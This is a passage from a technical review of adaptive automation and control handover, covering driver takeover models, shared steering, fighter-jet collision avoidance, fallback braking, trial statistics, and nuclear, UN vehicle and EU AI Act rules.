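The large improvement suggests that a model of human mistakes can be more useful here than a model of good driving. But every takeover in this test ended in a collision, so a program that warned constantly would have scored 100%. The designer also needs to know how often the model warns during takeovers that end safely. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from the human limits and how much from updating them.

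The researchers checked whether the four numbers reflect the driver's real state by comparing them with eye movements. When the model inferred unusually poor perception, the eye tracker usually recorded unusual gaze data too. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any overlap in time counted as a match and the thresholds classed a large share of all gaze data as unusual, so many matches would happen by chance.

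A driver can take over quickly and still crash. In one of the crashes, the driver had 8 seconds' warning and braked after about one second, which would count as a success in any study of takeover times. The driver then moved into the next lane to avoid the roadworks and collided with a car coming up from behind, 9.4 seconds after taking control. The model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds in advance. Such crashes were common. The 200 in the sample were about 57% of the total, which implies roughly 350 collisions in 1,312 takeovers. The 57 drivers with a fixed 7 seconds' warning had none. The difference probably comes more from the traffic and the shortest warnings than from the drivers, so a time budget that is safe in one scenario may be dangerous in another.

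### Switching at once or gradually

An abrupt switch is easy to understand because only the car or the person is driving at any moment, but the person has to steer accurately from the start. In a gradual transfer, both steer for a few seconds while the car's influence declines. Control is then briefly shared instead of traded, which brings back the risk that the two will work against each other.

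Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, treat the transfer as a game with two players who both turn the steering wheel. Each wants to keep the car near a reference path without too much effort. In simplified form, each player minimises

*J* = ∫ (*q* × tracking error² + effort²) d*t*,

where *q* is how much that player cares about staying on the path. At every moment the method computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of steering strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone.

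The method changes the two values of *q* instead of mixing the steering forces directly. The driver's *q* is α times its maximum, and the car's is 1 − α times its own. When α is 0 the car does all the tracking, and when it is 1 the driver does. During the transfer,

α = 1 − min(0.5 + *k*₁ × |distance from path| + *k*₂ × |heading error|, 1).

With invented values of 0.2 per metre for *k*₁ and 1 per radian for *k*₂, α is 0.2 when the car is 1 metre off the path and its heading is off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). The car then does most of the correcting. As the driver gets back to the path, α rises to 0.5.

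The driver's weight, α, cannot rise above 0.5 during the transfer, even if the driver performs perfectly, and it jumps to 1 when the transfer ends. A driver who is still struggling at that point could go from almost no weight to full weight, so the method delays the abrupt switch but does not remove it. A designer could fix this by letting α rise above 0.5 when the driver is doing well and ending the transfer only once α is close to 1.

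To make the simulated drivers realistic, Shehmar and colleagues recorded ten people following a set path in a simulator and estimated how much each cared about different kinds of error. They then simulated single and double lane changes at 120 km/h with a 5-second transfer. The abrupt switch had the highest total error in both. In the double lane change, equal sharing reduced the error by 10.6%. The adaptive method did best, with a reported reduction of 14.4%, though it is unclear whether this is relative to the abrupt switch or to equal sharing. For one driver in the single lane change, the steering input ranged from −2.0 to 1.9 with the abrupt switch and from −0.9 to 0.9 with the adaptive method.

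The drivers in all of these transfers were simulated. They were fully attentive from the start and had the reference path, so they did not have to regain situation awareness, which is the hardest part of a real handover. The result shows that two competent controllers with the same goal follow a path better than one. Real drivers might be confused if the wheel resisted them, or might leave the work to the car because it was still steering.

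A gradual transfer also requires the machine to keep working during the handover. This is reasonable when a car hands over because of roadworks ahead, but impossible when the car can no longer detect the lane or when an autopilot has lost its airspeed readings, as on Air France 447. Designers who choose a gradual transfer therefore still need an abrupt one for failures, and drivers have to practise both.

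### When the machine takes control from the person

A machine can wait until the last moment to take control from a person, because it does not need several seconds to regain attention. The best-known example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Like the safety filter that Singletary and colleagues tested, it repeatedly simulates an immediate recovery, and it compares the resulting path with a stored map of the terrain. When further delay would mean hitting the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then gives control back. The pilot can override it.

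The system has saved more than ten pilots. In 2016 it recovered a diving F-16 whose student pilot had passed out during a hard turn. The number of rescues doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that were not needed. But an unconscious pilot cannot recover the aircraft, so in such cases the system almost certainly prevented the crash.

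Acting late also makes the system acceptable to pilots. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a computer that pulled up early would interfere with their work. The system waits until almost any pilot would already have pulled up, so false alarms are rare and it does not have to estimate whether the pilot is tired, distracted or unconscious. Its human model is simply the assumption that a pilot who has not pulled up by then is not going to.

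Success in fighters does not justify giving cars a general power to overrule drivers, because avoiding a collision is harder for a car. The ground does not move and can be mapped in advance, whereas a car has to recognise other vehicles with its sensors, which the two Mach-E cars failed to do. A fighter can also nearly always escape upwards, while a car may have traffic on both sides.

### When nobody takes over

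Some drivers will not respond to any warning, because they are asleep, ill or sure that the alarm is false. Unlike a Level 4 car, a Level 3 car relies on the driver to take over, so the designer must decide how long the car waits for a response and what it does if there is none.

Waiting uses up the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards an obstacle and keeps its speed until the last moment it can still stop. The table uses the earlier distribution of takeover times, with a median of 3 seconds and a log-spread of 0.5.

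| Braking | Time budget | Latest moment to start braking | Drivers who have not yet taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (4 m/s²) | 7 s | 3.5 s after the warning | 37% |
| Firm (4 m/s²) | 10 s | 6.5 s | 6% |
| Very hard (8 m/s²) | 7 s | 5.3 s | 13% |
| Very hard (8 m/s²) | 10 s | 8.3 s | 2% |

With a 7-second budget and firm braking, the car would have to stop waiting for more than a third of drivers, most of whom were about to respond. It could wait longer and then brake very hard, but braking that hard endangers the traffic behind and may fail on a wet road.

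The car should start slowing down when it gives the warning. Braking fairly gently, at 2 m/s², it stops in 193 metres, just short of an obstacle that was 7 seconds (194 metres) away. This takes about 14 seconds, which gives the driver twice as long to take over, and all but 0.1% of the drivers in the example would have done so by then. The car also does not have to predict whether anyone will respond. The drawback is that every unnecessary warning slows the car and the traffic behind it.

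A prediction that the driver will not respond could justify braking harder or earlier, but most such predictions are false if drivers rarely fail to respond, as with alarms for overload. If one driver in 100 fails to respond, and the prediction is right for 96% of the drivers who respond and 96% of those who don't, about four out of five predictions of no response are false. The car can still act on such a prediction by repeating the alarm or slowing down a little more, since neither does much harm if the driver is ready.

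Stopping is not always safe, as the stationary Honda in the San Antonio crash shows. A car that can still detect the lanes should try to reach the hard shoulder, and one that cannot may have to stop where it is with its hazard lights on. The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed, so a car that hands over control because its camera is blocked cannot rely on that camera to find the shoulder.

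No fallback helps if the car detects neither the hazard nor the driver's inattention, as happened in San Antonio. A car should therefore let its driver stop watching only where it can detect the dangers it is likely to meet and stop safely if the driver doesn't respond.

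## Testing, approving and monitoring the system

Before a manufacturer sells a car that lets its driver stop watching, someone has to show that the driver and the fallback will cope between them. Engineers build up this evidence in stages, from models to real people in real conditions. Dickerson, in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, presents a scale of nine "human readiness levels" that follows this order. Modelling is at level 4, high-fidelity simulation at level 6, testing by representative users in the operational environment at level 7, and normal use with systematic monitoring at level 9. For a system that changes its level of automation, the main stages before normal use are:

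| Stage | Hazards it can reveal | Hazards it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model analysis | Mode confusion, and situations in which no permitted action is safe | Anything caused by behaviour that the human model leaves out |
| Simulation with a human model | Late warnings, and control that switches back and forth because help lowers workload | The same, plus delays that the model gets wrong |
| Simulator trials with representative operators | Confusion about who is in control, slow takeovers, person and machine working against each other | Rare lapses, and habits that take months to form |
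| Supervised operation | Sensor errors, and traffic or weather that nobody simulated | Neither acting, because the supervisor steps in |

The San Antonio driver had driven his car more than 11,000 miles before the crash, far more than anyone drives in a simulator trial. Supervised operation lasts longer than a simulator trial, but the supervisor's job is to watch the road, so supervisors poorly represent customers who have stopped watching it.

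Each stage costs more than the one before, so it makes sense to find as many faults as possible early. If a later stage reveals new behaviour, the designer should return to the model analysis, as in the refinement loop that Hajnorouzi and colleagues proposed.

### What 24 successes can show

Suppose 24 operators each face one handover in a simulator, and all take over in time. Trials of this size are common, and Vogl and colleagues, for example, tested 24 aviators. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 24 successes is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is 5% when *p* is 11.7%. The trial therefore rules out only failure rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence.

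To support a claim that the failure rate is below *p*, a trial without failures needs at least

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

operators, or roughly 3/*p*. A claim of 1% takes 299. If one operator fails, the trial needs 473, and if two fail, it needs 628. The designer has to decide how many failures to allow before starting, because otherwise it is tempting to keep adding operators until the result looks good.

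A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the rate the designer claims, the chance of 299 successes in a row is 22%. Allowing two failures among 628 operators raises the chance of passing to 39%.

Testing the same people repeatedly doesn't make up for testing too few people. Suppose that 5% of people never respond to a warning and everyone else always does. A group of 24 has a 29% chance of including none of the people who never respond, and repeating the test with that group would not reveal them. Liang and colleagues tested 57 drivers in nine takeovers each, and none of them crashed. But with only 57 drivers, up to about 5% of similar drivers might still crash at least once in the same nine situations.

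Nuclear plants have an even harder problem because licensed crews are scarce. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment had eight crews in each condition. Even if all eight crews in a trial succeed, the result rules out only failure rates above 31%. Small trials are much better at showing why people fail, or which of two designs works better, than at measuring a low failure rate.

Dividing a safety claim into parts can reduce the number of volunteers needed to test it. Suppose a car's failure rate must be below one in 10,000 handovers. Testing this directly would take about 30,000 drivers. The designer could instead show that fewer than 1% of drivers fail to respond, and that the fallback fails in fewer than 1% of those cases. Testing the first claim takes 299 drivers, and testing the second takes 299 runs without a driver. Each result has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the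 combined claim is at least 90%, rather than 95%.

This works only if engineers test the fallback in the conditions where drivers fail to respond. If drivers respond badly in fog and the car's camera also works badly in fog, a fallback tested on clear days will look safer than it is.

### The US nuclear regulator's review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a review to find out what was known about adaptive automation and what its inspectors would need to assess it. The review, *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), draws on published research, consultations with vendors and other specialists, and a visit to a company that was designing a nuclear plant with such automation.

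In the studies reviewed, adaptive automation generally improved task performance and helped operators understand the automation. The results on situation awareness were mixed. Workload was likely to be lower than with manual control but higher than with static automation, although in Parasuraman's experiment with unmanned vehicles it was lower than with either. Some studies compared adaptive automation only with manual control, so, as in Johnson's meta-analysis, part of the benefit may come from automation of any kind.

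O'Hara and Higgins, like Johnson, count changes in the level of automation as adaptive even when the operator orders them. The operator orders the changes in both of their examples from the nuclear industry, General Electric's PGCS and Électricité de France's FITNESS, so these systems are no evidence that a computer can safely decide when to change the level of automation in a control room.

There is even less evidence on recovery from automation failure. O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps. In it, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had non-professionals monitor an aircraft's engines while they tracked a target and managed fuel. The computer normally did the engine monitoring, but some participants had to do it themselves for a while. Afterwards, those participants were about 66% better at monitoring for automation failures.

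The experiment supports giving people regular practice, but it measured whether they noticed a failure, not whether they could recover from it. One group got the task back on a fixed schedule, so the benefit may not come from adapting to the operator's state. A static design with scheduled manual periods might work as well.

O'Hara and Higgins recommend measuring how the operators and the automation achieve a result, as well as whether they achieve it. A crew may keep the plant safe in a test while badly overloaded or mistaken about what the automation is doing, and then fail when conditions change slightly. Their list of measures therefore includes monitoring, situation awareness, workload, communication and trust. They also see promise in a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are understood and under control. They describe a version by Skraaning and Strand, who want evaluators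 to consider the lowest scores as well as the averages.

Trials should also include automation that gives wrong advice, not just automation that stops working. When automation fails silently, the operator may at least notice that something is missing. In an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch that the review describes, students followed incorrect advice in about half of the cases where they could have.

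### Has the guidance improved since 2020?

At the time of the review, the NRC had five guidelines specifically on adaptive automation. They call for predefined roles, controls for changing the level, advance notice of automatic changes, an explanation of what triggered a change, and confirmation that it has happened. O'Hara and Higgins found no guidance on how many levels operators can keep track of, where to set the thresholds, or how long each level should last.

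In a companion report, *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes checked the NRC's review criteria one by one. The criteria for detecting failures and for general validation were mostly adequate, but those for triggers and levels were not. One gap affects testing directly. Evaluators are supposed to identify the operator's main tasks in each scenario, but with adaptive automation these tasks change with the level of automation. A test based on a single task list could mark an operator down for not doing a task that was the computer's job at the time.

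These gaps seem to remain. The NRC published a new edition of its interface guidelines in January 2026. The summary in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) lists minor updates to five sections and one new section, but the automation section is not among them. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists a study of autonomous reactor operation published in May and one on function allocation that still had no publication date in late August. Dickerson notes that the NRC's criteria for reviewing function allocation rely mainly on research and standards from the 1980s and 1990s.

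*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes a new licensing rule, Part 53, which requires reactor designs to use state-of-the-art human factors principles. NRC staff can now review a design in more depth if it is novel or depends heavily on people. But Morrow and Hughes Green, who work for the NRC, write that guidance on autonomous operation is still in development. An applicant with adaptive automation can therefore expect close questioning but few numerical design limits.

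### UN rules for cars

Carmakers have much more specific rules. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's input. When it took effect in January 2021, it allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, it has allowed up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

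When the car asks the driver to take over, it has to follow this timetable:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and suspends entertainment on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel |
| Up to at least 10 seconds | Keeps driving, and may slow down |
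| After that, if the driver has not responded | Begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that ends with the car stopped |

The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre. After a severe failure, it can start the manoeuvre at once. If a problem is foreseeable, such as the end of the motorway, the car must request a driver takeover early enough that it can still stop before reaching that point.

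These limits determine how far ahead the car must make the request. A car that keeps going at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². It must therefore make the request at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway, unless it slows down while waiting. The car must make the request as soon as it detects a problem that nobody could have foreseen, such as a load falling from a truck. If a crash is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary, even if the 10 seconds are not over.

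The car also has to check that the driver is available. It must detect at least two signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it requests a takeover. If the car uses all of this time, a driver who fell asleep could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at full speed, before the car began to stop. This is acceptable only because the car must be able to drive safely in the meantime. Blinking shows that a driver is probably awake, but an awake driver may still not know what is happening on the road.

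The rules for completing the handover are stricter. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking mainly at the road. The driver can also take over by steering firmly enough. Once the automation is off, the car can't automatically switch to another system that continues to steer or control speed, so the driver doesn't have to work out which assistance has replaced it. The car may, however, reduce its steering support gradually.

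Drivers can generally override the car at any time, but the car may weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This exception permits the hard protection that drivers in Inagaki's experiments did not fully accept.

Level 2 systems come under separate UN rules on driver control assistance systems. According to the 2024 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems assist but never replace the driver, who remains responsible for the car.

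A broader UN regulation on automated driving, provisionally No. 185, will not be in force by the end of 2026. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

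The new regulation relies less on fixed tests. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), manufacturers have to show that they manage safety systematically, present a safety case, and monitor and report on their cars in service. This approach suits rare failures, which no affordable test can rule out, but it makes approval depend more on how well the authorities can judge a manufacturer's argument.

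A parallel global regulation is similar. In June, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) listed a proposal that would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of every simulation toolchain. If this applied to simulated drivers, a manufacturer presenting a successful simulation would also have to state which kinds of human behaviour it left out.

### European rules on AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published non-binding guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. The paper distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI does tasks that the designer has assigned to it, from collaboration, in which the person and the AI can change the division of tasks as they work. Collaboration requires them to share an understanding of the situation, so a cockpit that reallocates tasks during flight must support that shared understanding as well as have a reliable autopilot.

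Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. These requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft that have their own EU approval laws, but the EU must take them into account when it writes new rules under those laws. They can apply directly to AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply.

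The Act as adopted in 2024 set compliance dates of 2 August 2026 for uses such as electricity supply and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Designers should check the current consolidated text before planning around either pair of dates.

A right to override does not guarantee effective oversight, as the Air France 447 and San Antonio crashes show. A designer who takes Article 14 seriously would have to test whether people notice in time that they need to intervene.

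### Systems that keep learning after approval

An approval covers the system that the authorities assessed, so a system that changes its own behaviour may no longer be covered. Regulation No. 157 requires an identification number for the software that affects the approved characteristics and has procedures for updates and for extending an approval. If a carmaker's whole fleet learned a new rule for when to request a takeover, the carmaker would probably have to treat the change as a software update, even though no engineer had written the rule.

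The European aviation guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval. The AI Act is less strict and does not require a new assessment for a change that the provider planned in advance and documented in the original assessment. It also requires providers to limit the risk that a system learns from biased results of its own earlier decisions.

A practical solution is to get a range of behaviour approved and let the system learn only within it. For example, a car might learn to give one driver 12 seconds and another 15, but never less than 10. The manufacturer can then test the whole range before selling the car. The limits κ that Basich and colleagues place on learning can be used to set this legally approved range. Changes outside the range, including a new human model for the whole fleet, should be tested as a numbered software version.

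### Monitoring the human model in service

Normal use finally provides enough handovers to study rare behaviour. If one driver in 10,000 fails to respond, a trial with 299 people will probably not include such a driver, but a fleet with 50,000 handovers a month will have about five such failures. The designer can learn from them only if the system records the right information. For each change of level, the log should include:

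- the time, the software version, and the level before and after
- the trigger, with the measured value and the threshold
- who ordered the change, and whether anyone refused or reversed it
- what the human model predicted the operator would do
- what the operator did, including when they first responded and when they had stable control

The log must record who ordered each change because the data from the Philadelphia crash did not show this. It should also include predictions that did not lead to a change. Otherwise, the designer can study only the moments when the system acted and will never find the overloaded operators it failed to help.

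The designer can then compare the predictions with what people do. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of drivers will take longer than 6 seconds to take over, or about 10 in 200 handovers. If 21 take longer, the model is probably wrong, because if it were correct, only about one in 900 such samples would have 21 or more. A designer who checks a new sample every week would still get a false alarm in about 6% of years, so the threshold for acting has to allow for repeated checks.

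The system's own actions can hide errors in the model. If a car predicts that a driver will be slow and starts braking immediately, nobody finds out how quickly the driver would have responded. The designer can test such predictions by giving a small random share of the drivers predicted to be slow the standard time budget instead of a longer one, if the standard budget is safe for them. If it is not, the designer has to test the predictions in a simulator.

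Overrides are a useful warning sign in both directions. More overrides may mean that an update has made the machine worse or that operators have lost trust in it. Since a lack of overrides can mean either approval or inattention, the designer needs a prediction to compare it with. If the model expects an attentive supervisor to override 2% of actions, the chance of no overrides in 400 actions is only 0.03%, and the designer should check whether the supervisor is still watching. Other signs include:

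| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Operators reverse changes within a few seconds | The trigger acts at the wrong time, or the change surprises people |
| Takeovers come closer and closer to the deadline | Drivers have learned how long they can wait |
| Control changes more often in the same conditions | A threshold no longer suits the operators or the sensors |
| More data from the operator is missing | A sensor is failing, or people are covering it |

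The second sign is easy to miss because every takeover still counts as a success. Designers should therefore track the slowest takeovers and the time left over, as well as the number of failures.

When behaviour diverges from the model's predictions, the system should return to a fixed level of automation that does not depend on the faulty model. This need not be manual control, and switching to manual immediately could cause the accident the designer wants to prevent. A car can finish the current stretch with its standard time budget and ordinary fallback, then keep the feature off after the next stop. A control room can keep its current level until the plant is stable, then move to an intermediate level the crew has practised.

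If only one operator behaves differently, the fixed level may be needed only for that person. If many do, the manufacturer should apply it to every vehicle or plant that uses the same human model. Before allowing the level to change again, the designer should correct the model and repeat the tests, starting with the model analysis.
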